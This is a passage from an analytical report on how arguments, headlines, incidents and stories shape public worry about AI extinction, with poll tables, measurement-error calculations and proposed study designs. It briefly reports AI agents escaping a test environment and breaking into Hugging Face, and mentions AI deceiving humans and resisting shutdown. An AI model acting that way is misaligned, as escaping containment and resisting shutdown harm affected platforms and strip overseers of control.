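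We would expect this if the arguments persuaded people, since the arguments would be new mainly to newcomers. Familiarity had no significant link with people's estimates before the talk, so newcomers weren't just catching up with everyone else. But newcomers may also have held their opinions less firmly and been more willing to follow any confident speaker. Their confidence rose by 0.80 on a five-point scale, compared with 0.30 for the whole group, which is a large rise after an hour on a difficult subject. People also reported their familiarity only after the event, when those impressed by a new argument might have decided that they had known very little.

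The study's main weakness is that it had no control group. Kestin and Soares calculate in their study that the upward movement is 3,734 times as likely under the best-fitting explanation as it would be if people were equally likely to move up or down. This is strong evidence that estimates rose, but it doesn't show why. Some people may have wanted to agree with the speaker they had just heard. Another 40 people completed only the first survey, and if they were less impressed than those who completed both, the average change is too high.

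The audience had also chosen to attend a talk about extinction, and 93% agreed beforehand that reducing the risk should be a global priority. A sceptical audience might have reacted differently. The organisers of a similar event could invite more people than the room holds, choose at random who gets a seat, and survey everyone afterwards.

### Headlines about catastrophe

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) included control groups in the three online experiments they report in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran the experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people in total, 1,500 of them British and the rest American. They randomly assigned people to read five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, or to read nothing. They used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style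 of the *New York Times* to keep the writing consistent across topics.

The table shows how much the headlines about existential risk changed people's average answers, compared with reading nothing. An asterisk marks results that remained statistically significant after correcting for testing the 69 hypotheses registered in advance. Without this correction, about three of the 69 would have looked significant by chance even if the headlines had no effect.

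| Belief | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI can cause existential harm (1–10) | – | – | +0.31 |
| AI can cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| AI can cause immediate harm (1–10) | – | – | +0.14 |
| Immediate harm is likely within ten years (1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Immediate harm would have a large impact (1–10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

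The largest effect in the first row is 7% of the scale's range. It is also an effect on what people think AI could do, not on how much they worry about it. Participants rated how likely it was that AI would "cause or be capable of causing" a harm, and someone can think AI capable of a catastrophe without expecting one. Hoes and Gilardi noticed this problem after the first experiment and added separate questions about likelihood and impact.

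They were mainly interested in whether talk of extinction distracts people from problems such as bias and misinformation. Only the −0.42 in the last row supports this, and it just misses significance after the correction. The June experiment didn't reproduce it, and its p-value implies a margin of error of about 0.3 points, so it makes a fall of more than 0.2 points unlikely. If the two estimates are about equally precise, their average is

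(−0.42 + 0.11) ÷ 2 ≈ −0.15,

with a margin of error of about 0.2. The headlines may therefore have had no effect on how serious people thought the immediate harms would be, or they may have reduced it very slightly.

The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that the experiments count against a simple version of the distraction hypothesis for individuals, but do not settle what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

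It is less clear whether warnings make people expect to lose control of AI. Hou and colleagues included Doomsday articles to check whether a single reading session could change views at all, but the articles had no clear effect on that belief.

All these studies gave people reasons to worry or reports that others were worried. None taught people how AI works, so they don't test the knowledge deficit model. But they show that informing the public could raise or lower worry, depending on the information.

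### Convincing people and getting them to act

A message can make extinction seem more likely to people without leading them to act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that those about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them. Messages about existential risk ranked last in every demographic group. The paper suggests that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and can't connect extinction to their own lives. These explanations are plausible, but a ranking of messages can't show which is right.

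Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) suggests another explanation, that people find the danger implausible until they hear of a real example. In late July, Engagious ran dial tests, in which participants turn a dial to show how they react to each part of a message. It told groups of conservatives and liberals that they should worry about catastrophic risks because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned about them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

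Earlier that month, OpenAI's AI agents had escaped an isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. For the second round, in August, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with an account of the break-in. Most participants hadn't heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious reports a sizable persuasive effect and says participants no longer dismissed future dangers as implausible fearmongering.

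This evidence is interesting but much weaker than an experiment would provide, because Engagious was looking for a message that would build support for regulation and changed other parts of the script between rounds. The new version also acknowledged that the risks sounded like science fiction. Participants responded by mentioning *The Terminator*, *2001: A Space Odyssey* and other films, so the incident may have persuaded them partly because it resembled a story they already knew. Engagious could have tested this by randomly assigning some groups to hear about the incident without any reference to Hollywood.

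Accepting the danger also affected support for regulation less than one might expect. In the first round, participants supported all six proposed regulations whether or not they worried about catastrophe.

### What repeated polls found before July 2026

Polls can show whether attitudes changed outside a lecture hall or an online experiment, but only if pollsters repeat the same question. Our World in Data points out that comparable long-run data on attitudes to AI are rare because pollsters ask most questions only once.

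The best long-running survey of general concern about AI comes from the Pew Research Center, which has asked Americans about AI in daily life every year since 2021.

| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited | 37% | 38% | 52% | 51% | 50% | 52% |
| More excited than concerned | 18% | 15% | 10% | 11% | 10% | 9% |

Almost all of the rise in concern about AI came between Pew's 2022 and 2023 surveys, as ChatGPT was becoming widely known. Concern rose by 13 to 16 points in every age group, which suggests a cause that affected nearly everyone. ChatGPT is the obvious candidate, but Pew's question can't show whether people had learned what AI could do or were reacting to alarming news about it.

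The share of adults who are more concerned than excited about AI has stayed flat since 2023 because large changes within age groups cancelled out. Among adults under 30, it rose from 42% to 55%, while among those aged 50 to 64 it fell from 59% to 47%. Worry about jobs may explain much of the rise among young people. In Pew's surveys, the share of under-30s who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 61% to 73% between 2024 and 2026. Gallup (2026) found a similar rise in a single year, from 62% to 75%. So a rise in general concern about AI isn't necessarily a rise in fear of superintelligence.

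YouGov has repeatedly asked Americans how concerned they are that AI will cause "the end of the human race". The table combines YouGov's earlier results with those from YouGov (2025) and YouGov (2026).

| Date | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|
| April 2023 | 46% |
| Late 2024 | 36% |
| March 2025 | 37% |
| June 2025 | 43% |
| April 2026 | 45% |

Each of the last two polls has a margin of error of about 4 points, so the margin for the difference between them is

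√(4² + 3.8²) ≈ 5.5 points.

The 2-point rise between June 2025 and April 2026 could therefore be chance. Other answers were just as stable over those months. The share who expected AI's effects on society to be negative was 47% in June 2025 and 46% in April 2026, after rising from 34% in December 2024. The share who were very concerned about deepfakes was 63% in both June 2025 and April 2026.

This stability makes a later rise in worry better evidence that something new caused it. If worry had been climbing steadily until the summer of 2026, a further rise in September might have happened anyway.

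The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked mostly the same people some of the same questions about AI in two 2026 surveys, one in spring and one in summer that ended on 19 July. This reduces the chance differences that arise when each poll interviews different people. Among the 1,241 people who took part in both, opposition to building data centres nearby rose by 12.5 points. The share who expected AI to have a negative impact on the United States fell by only 1.4 points, which is within the 3.7-point margin of error. People's opinions about AI can evidently change quickly on a concrete local issue while their general outlook stays the same.

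### The incidents of July and the warnings of September

Kobe Yank-Jacobs, discussing a poll by The Argument that predates the Hugging Face incident, worried that it would take a crisis to make voters care about AI. The incident was a small test of this idea, but it could affect only people who had heard of it:

change in the whole population = share who heard of the event × average change among them.

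Suppose 20% of Americans had heard of the incident by mid-August, and it raised the share of them who worried about extinction by 15 points. The national share would rise by only 3 points. A pollster would need about 4,400 people in each of two polls, four times as many as YouGov usually interviews, to have an 80% chance of detecting a change that small. So an event can have a considerable effect on people who follow the news without visibly changing the national figure.

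In September, warnings and resignations by people at AI companies reached a much larger audience. That month, YouGov reported that Americans' concerns were "rising quickly". In Britain, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* appeared in the same week as a series of warnings. The timing is consistent with the warnings having an effect, but Americans were also hearing about AI in an election campaign, and news of the July incident was still spreading.

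For worry about extinction, the best comparison uses YouGov's September figures of 61% for liberals and 44% for conservatives. About 27% of adults call themselves liberal, so if everyone else was as worried as conservatives, the national figure was roughly

0.27 × 61% + 0.73 × 44% ≈ 49%.

That would be 4 points higher than in April, which is within the margin of error. Moderates were probably more worried than conservatives, so the real rise may have been larger. Worry about extinction therefore probably increased between April and September, but these figures aren't evidence of a sudden national panic.

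Differences in question wording can easily be mistaken for a sharp rise in concern. In September, the Quinnipiac University Poll found 73% concerned, 28 points above YouGov's April figure, but Quinnipiac asked only about a potential threat, which is easier to agree with. Even one changed word can matter. YouGov found 41% concerned about "a technology" ending the human race, and adding that result to the series on AI would create a small dip just before the April poll, even if nobody had changed their mind.

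### Learning, alarm and trust

If worry did rise after these events, people may have learned something relevant, felt alarmed, or followed people they trust. Only the first would be a sign that people understand the danger better.

Bayes' rule shows how people could learn from arguments and events. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that people will lose control of advanced AI, or odds of 1 to 9. She then hears about the Hugging Face incident and judges that such an incident is twice as likely if AI is hard to control as if it isn't. Her odds double to 2 to 9, or about 18%. Someone who already knew that AI agents sometimes escape their test environments would have less to learn from the news, so she should change her estimate less. The Harvard newcomers fit this pattern, since they changed their estimates more than people who already knew the arguments.

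Alarm can change people's attitudes without such reasoning. Under the affect heuristic, a frightening story makes people feel worse about AI in general, so a break-in at a software platform may make them more pessimistic about AI's medical benefits, even though it isn't evidence about them. If trust explains the change instead, people's reactions should differ depending on whom they listen to. Engagious' first round seems to be an example, because the same executives' warnings convinced liberals but not conservatives. The different trends among liberals and conservatives in YouGov's polls also fit this explanation, but people with different beliefs could draw different conclusions from the same facts.

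| If people mainly | Worry should rise most among | It should affect | After several months it should |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned something | Those who know what happened and hadn't expected it | Beliefs about controlling AI | Last |
| Felt alarmed | Those who found the news most frightening | Views of AI in general | Fade, unless more bad news follows |
| Followed others | Those who trust the people giving the warning | Whatever those people warned about | Change if those people change their minds |

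To check these predictions, a pollster would need to interview the same people before and after an event. Annenberg already has such a panel but would need to add a question about extinction, a short quiz on what happened, and questions about how frightened people felt and whom they trusted. Quiz scores could still be misleading, since worried people may follow the news more closely and so score higher.

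An experiment would avoid that problem. Researchers could tell all participants the same facts about a real incident that few had heard of, but randomly vary whether the account was plain or frightening and whether it came from a company executive, a politician or an independent investigator. If the frightening version raised worry more than the plain one, the difference would be due to alarm. If people reacted only when the account came from someone they trusted, trust would matter too. But trust and learning are hard to separate completely, because hardly anyone can examine OpenAI's computer logs, and most people can learn about an incident only by believing someone who has.

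A deliberative panel could test whether people stay worried about superintelligence after hearing the best objections. Organisers would invite a random sample of the public to spend several days questioning experts who disagree about the subject, and compare their views months later with those of a similar group who weren't invited. Worry that came only from frightening headlines should shrink. If worry grew or stayed the same, such headlines would be a much less convincing explanation for it.

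## Can knowledge and stories be compared fairly as predictors?

The studies published so far don't allow a fair comparison. Researchers have measured knowledge, values and exposure to stories with questions of very different quality, and some nearly repeat the attitude they are meant to predict. The three predictors also share causes, such as education. A story known to everyone can't explain why one person worries more than another, even if it frightens them both.

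### How measurement error weakens a predictor

Someone who rates her knowledge of AI as 3 out of 5 today might choose 2 or 4 next week without having learned or forgotten anything. This noise makes any real link between knowledge and worry look weaker. As with the science quizzes, the correlation a survey finds is the true correlation multiplied by √(reliability of the predictor × reliability of the attitude measure), where a reliability of 1 means no noise.

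Suppose knowledge and a value each have a true correlation with worry of 0.30 in size, so each accounts for 9% of the variance. The researcher measures worry well (reliability 0.9), knowledge with a single self-rating (0.4) and the value with a scale of several questions (0.8). She will then find:

knowledge: 0.30 × √(0.4 × 0.9) = 0.18, so R² = 3.2%

value: 0.30 × √(0.8 × 0.9) ≈ 0.25, so R² = 6.5%

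The value seems to explain twice as much as knowledge, although the true links are equal.

Real surveys have the same imbalance. *The Future of Farming* (Bingaman and Tellesen, 2025) asked 601 Californians one question about how often they watched science fiction and four about deference to scientific authority, the belief that scientists should make the decisions about science. The four-question scale had an estimated reliability of 0.82. The standardized association with expecting AI to be good for agriculture was about 0.29 for deference and about −0.11 for watching science fiction.

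Measurement error alone probably can't explain that gap. The true links would be equally strong only if the science fiction question had a reliability of about 0.13, which would mean that 87% of the variation in answers was noise. This estimate is rough because the formula is for simple correlations and these figures come from a regression. Nobody knows the question's actual reliability. Researchers usually estimate reliability from how well the answers to several similar questions agree, but with a single question they have to ask the same people again a few weeks later.

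Measurement error in one predictor can also make another look stronger than it is. Suppose that knowledge has a correlation of −0.30 with worry, and that trust in institutions has a correlation of 0.5 with knowledge but no effect on worry. With perfect measures, trust would have a coefficient of zero in a model that included knowledge. If the knowledge measure has a reliability of 0.4, the coefficient for trust is −0.10. The measure misses much of what people know, so the trust coefficient picks up part of the association between knowledge and worry.

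### Predictors that nearly repeat the attitude

The techno-scepticism scale that O'Shaughnessy and colleagues used overlaps with worry about AI. For example, it includes the statement "I am worried about where all this technology is leading". A link between the scale and worry about AI may therefore show little more than that people answer similar questions similarly.

Some overlaps are harder to spot from a predictor's name. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025) reports that people with more "trust in science" were less concerned about AI. But its measure of trust covered optimism about what scientific and technological development does for society, and AI is one such development. In Bingaman and Tellesen's survey, one of the four statements about deference was that scientists should make the decisions about research on AI in agriculture, and someone very alarmed by that research might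 be reluctant to agree.

Predictors overlap most with the outcome when researchers predict one judgment of AI from others. In the German study by Brauner and colleagues, people's ratings of AI's risks and benefits explained 82% of the variance in their overall evaluation of AI. *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) instead used age, gender and readiness for technology and AI as predictors, and explained only about 6% of the variance in perceived risk and 10% in perceived benefit. The 82% reflects how people combine their opinions of AI into an overall evaluation, so it is less useful than the smaller figures for understanding where those opinions come from.

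An overlapping predictor can still be useful. A general distrust of technology, for example, may be the real reason someone fears superintelligence, but that distrust could itself come from films, bad experiences with machines or a good understanding of them.

Knowledge tests can overlap with worry too. In its 2025 survey, Bryson Gillette gave 2,000 US adults a 16-question test of what AI can already do. It then asked whether various risks were good reasons not to develop superhuman AI, which it defined much as this report defines superintelligence.

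| Test score | Share of adults | Called possible human extinction a good reason not to develop it |
|---|---|---|
| High (12–16 correct) | 24% | 79% |
| Moderate (8–11) | 61% | 65% |
| Low (0–7) | 15% | 48% |

Differences between these three groups explain about 4% of the variance in the answers. People who knew more took the danger more seriously, which is the opposite of what the knowledge deficit model predicts. However, the correct answers included the claims that AI can already deceive humans and act to prevent its own shutdown. People who believed these claims scored higher and also had more reason to be alarmed.

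A Taiwanese test has the opposite problem. Wen and Chen (2024), in *Understanding public perceptions of revolutionary technology*, asked 502 adults in February 2020 what AI could do at the time, and marked "take over the world" as false. Anyone who thought AI could already do so lost a point, so this test penalised a belief that goes with alarm, whereas the other test rewarded one. Both answer keys are defensible, but a researcher can shift the measured link between knowledge and worry in either direction by choosing which facts to test.

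Careful reading may also explain part of the American result. About 23% of adults in the Bryson Gillette survey called human extinction a *bad* reason not to develop superhuman AI. Some of them probably misread the question, and people who misread questions also tend to do badly on tests. High scorers were more likely than low scorers to call curing diseases a good reason to develop expert-level AI (91% against 68%), so they weren't simply more negative about everything.

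Researchers can address this by leaving out overlapping questions from the start, as Flanders and Nungsari did when they excluded attitudes to AI from the values they used to group people. They can also calculate the result with and without the overlapping questions. Bryson Gillette, for example, could rescore its test without the questions on deception and shutdown. If high scorers still took extinction more seriously, the result would be much better evidence that knowledge goes with concern.

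### Shared causes and added variance

According to the University of Delaware, 67% of Americans who frequently watched science fiction in 2020 thought the country should do more to develop AI, compared with 55% of those who didn't watch it. Brewer and colleagues analysed the same survey with a broader measure of support for AI. They controlled for education, gender, party, religion, deference to scientific authority and several other characteristics, and found no statistically significant link between watching science fiction and support. Much of the original gap may therefore come from other differences between people who watch science fiction and people who don't.

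But controlling for a variable can hide part of the effect a researcher wants to measure. Films can't change a viewer's gender, so controlling for gender doesn't hide any of their effect. Films might change how much she defers to scientists, though, and if that changes her view of AI, controlling for deference hides part of the films' effect. A researcher who doesn't know whether the films or the deference came first can't tell whether the control is removing a spurious association or part of a real effect.

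Attitudes can also affect the predictors. Someone who fears superintelligence may read more about AI and so do better on a knowledge test. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues asked about values before they mentioned AI, so that thinking about AI wouldn't influence those answers. This was sensible, but worry about technology may have shaped people's values for years before the survey. The researchers also warn that models with different assumptions about what causes what can fit the same data equally well.

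To compare predictors that go together, researchers often report the added variance explained:

added R² = R² with the predictor − R² without it.

How much variance a predictor adds depends on which predictors are already in the model. Suppose knowledge and trust in institutions each correlate at −0.30 with worry and at 0.50 with each other. Each explains 9% of the variance by itself, but together they explain only 12%, because much of what they predict is the same. Whichever the researcher enters first explains 9% and the other adds 3%, so the first looks three times as important.

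She could average the two orders and credit each predictor with 6%. This treats them equally, but it doesn't show which one causes worry. If trust in teachers both helps people learn and calms them, knowledge might have no effect and still get half the credit.

*Who Is Skeptical About Scientific Innovation?* (2023) compared several worldviews in two Dutch samples, with 614 people in total, and found that spirituality was a key predictor of scepticism about AI. Lower faith in science contributed to that link, which makes the two predictors hard to separate. Entering faith in science into a statistical model first would probably make spirituality look weaker, but if spirituality reduces people's faith in science, the model would understate spirituality's influence.

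Surveying people twice helps establish the order of events, but it can hide the effects of stories they saw long before. When Brewer and colleagues predicted people's attitudes in autumn 2020, they included the same people's attitudes from March. The whole model had an R² of 0.485, and watching science fiction did not by itself predict who changed their mind. Allowing the links with science fiction, technology news and conversation to depend on one another explained less than 1 percentage point more of the variation in attitudes. But a film that changed someone's mind when she was twelve would already have influenced her answer in March, so a model of change over the next six months would miss its effect.

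### When everybody knows the same story

A predictor can explain differences between people only if people differ on it. Few people in most surveys know much about AI. SCIMEP (2025), a research group at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, reports that US adults answered about four of nine factual questions about AI correctly on average, and that 13% knew nothing. Wen and Chen left out anyone with formal training or a job in AI, which makes sense in a study of the lay public but removes the people with the most knowledge.

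Suppose that in a group with a wide range of knowledge, one standard deviation more of it goes with 0.3 standard deviations less worry, for an R² of 9%. In another group, knowledge varies only half as much, but each extra fact still goes with the same change in worry:

R² = (0.3² × 0.5²) ÷ (0.3² × 0.5² + 0.91) ≈ 2.4%.

The 0.91 is the variance from everything else. Knowledge now looks about a quarter as important, although its link with worry hasn't changed.

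For stories the problem may be worse. Imagine a scale of worry from 0 to 10, on which people who have never come across the story of a creation turning on its maker average 4. Knowing the story adds 2 points, and everything else that affects worry has a standard deviation of 2. If p is the share of people who know the story, then:

R² = p(1 − p) × 2² ÷ (p(1 − p) × 2² + 2²).

| Share who know the story | Average worry | Variance explained by knowing it |
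|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.0 | 0% |
| 50% | 5.0 | 20% |
| 98% | 6.0 | 2% |
| 100% | 6.0 | 0% |

In the last row, the story accounts for a third of the average person's worry but none of the differences between people. Similarly, if every household in a town drinks contaminated water, the water may cause most of the town's stomach illness, but comparing its households won't reveal that. An investigator would have to compare the town with a place that has clean water, or change the supply.

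Some people may not know the story. In the British survey by Cave and colleagues, only 44% said they had heard that AI might make computers more powerful than us, though some of the others had surely heard of *The Terminator*. People may also differ in how easily a story comes to mind. When Brewer and colleagues asked Americans for the first thing they thought of when they heard "artificial intelligence", 11% mentioned science fiction, and they were no less supportive of AI than others with similar characteristics. Another 13% mentioned dangers, such as machines taking over or people losing jobs, and they were less supportive. That second result is hard to interpret, because answering that AI is "scary" already expresses an attitude towards it.

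By the same reasoning, the deficit model could be right even if knowledge scores explain almost none of the differences in worry among the public. If nearly everyone knows too little about AI, ignorance could be raising worry across the whole public. A low R² is therefore evidence against the claim that knowledge explains who worries more, but it can't be used to estimate how worried a better-informed public would be.

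### What existing studies measured together

A search found no study that included values, tested AI knowledge and exposure to stories in one model. The closest studies included only some of these.

| Study | Tested AI knowledge | Exposure to stories | Values | Attitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and Chen | Yes | No | Yes | Risks, benefits and regulation of AI |
| Brewer and colleagues | No | Yes | Yes | Support for AI |
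| Bingaman and Tellesen | No | Yes | Yes | AI in agriculture and society |
| O'Shaughnessy and colleagues | No | No | Yes | Benefits, use and regulation of AI |

None of these studies measured worry about superintelligence, but the AIMS survey came closer. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) reports that 48% of US adults agreed in 2023 that AI was likely to cause human extinction. The survey also recorded how often people read or watched media about AI, but didn't separate news reports from films.

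Wen and Chen's study is the best available comparison of knowledge and values. They measured perceived risk by asking whether AI would change living standards, threaten human society and challenge its continuity. They measured political ideology using views on eight Taiwanese referendum issues, such as same-sex marriage and the death penalty. The table shows standardised coefficients from models that also controlled for age, education, income and other characteristics. Asterisks mark statistically significant coefficients.

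| Predictor | Perceived risk | Perceived benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Tested knowledge | 0.09 | 0.18* |
| Self-rated knowledge | −0.14* | 0.06 |
| Attention to science news | −0.08 | 0.18* |
| Respect for scientific authority | −0.05 | 0.22* |
| Political liberalism | −0.12* | 0.09 |
| R² for the whole model, adjusted for the number of predictors | 6% | 19% |

Wen and Chen conclude that knowledge, science news and respect for scientific authority predict attitudes to AI better than political ideology does. Their data support this for perceived benefits but not for perceived risk, which is closer to worry. Ideology had a significant link with perceived risk and tested knowledge didn't, but with about 500 people, each coefficient has a margin of error of roughly 0.09, so it's unclear which link is stronger.

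Tested and self-rated knowledge also predicted perceived risk in opposite directions. People who felt well informed saw less risk, while people who scored well on the test saw, if anything, slightly more. This was true even though anyone who thought AI could already take over the world lost a point on the test. A study that used only self-ratings would have reported that more knowledgeable people saw less risk.

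The participants were unusually well educated, with 79% holding at least a bachelor's degree, and they answered almost three years before ChatGPT was released. The results may not apply to less educated people or to the AI systems of 2026.

### A study that could settle the question

A decisive study would need a survey to explain why some people worry more than others, and an experiment to measure how lessons and stories change the average level of worry. The survey should define superintelligence, ask several questions about worry, and ask separately how likely people think a catastrophe is and how they feel about AI in daily life. It would also need much better predictors than existing studies have used.

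| Predictor | How to measure it |
|---|---|
| Knowledge | About 30 questions on how AI systems work, with none on how dangerous they are |
| Stories | Recognition of real plots mixed with invented ones, to catch people who claim to know everything |
| Values | Several questions each on equality, authority and personal freedom, with none on technology |

Before the main survey, the researchers should improve their measures of stories, values and knowledge until each has a reliability of about 0.8. They should recruit several thousand randomly chosen adults, plus extra AI researchers and people who have seen few films about AI, to widen the range of knowledge and exposure to stories. When they estimate R² for the general public, they should weight these extra groups down to their true share of the population. The three predictors can enter a model in six orders, and the researchers should publish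 how much explained variance each predictor adds in all six.

For the experiment, they could randomly assign people to a lesson on AI or on astronomy, and to a film about a rebellious superintelligence or an equally exciting film without one. The lessons and films should all last 90 minutes, so that neither side gets more time to change people's minds. Everyone would report their worry the next day and again six months later:

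worry = b₀ + b₁L + b₂F + b₃(L × F).

L is 1 for people who had the AI lesson and F is 1 for those who saw the AI film. If b₂ is positive and b₃ is negative, the film raises worry and the lesson reduces that effect.

If half the participants took each lesson and half watched each film, about 3,200 people would be enough to detect an average effect of 0.1 standard deviations from either the lesson or the film. Detecting a b₃ of the same size would take about 12,800 people. Researchers can't randomly assign values, but they could measure them beforehand and check whether the lesson calms people with some values and alarms people with others.

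In an experiment, a single film or lesson is a poor substitute for a childhood of films or a university degree. To study longer exposure, researchers could randomly assign school classes to a year-long course on AI or on science fiction and follow the pupils into adulthood.

The choice of lessons and films matters as much as their length, because some could calm people and others alarm them. The study should therefore use several of each, and people who disagree about how dangerous superintelligent AI is should choose them together before anyone sees the results.
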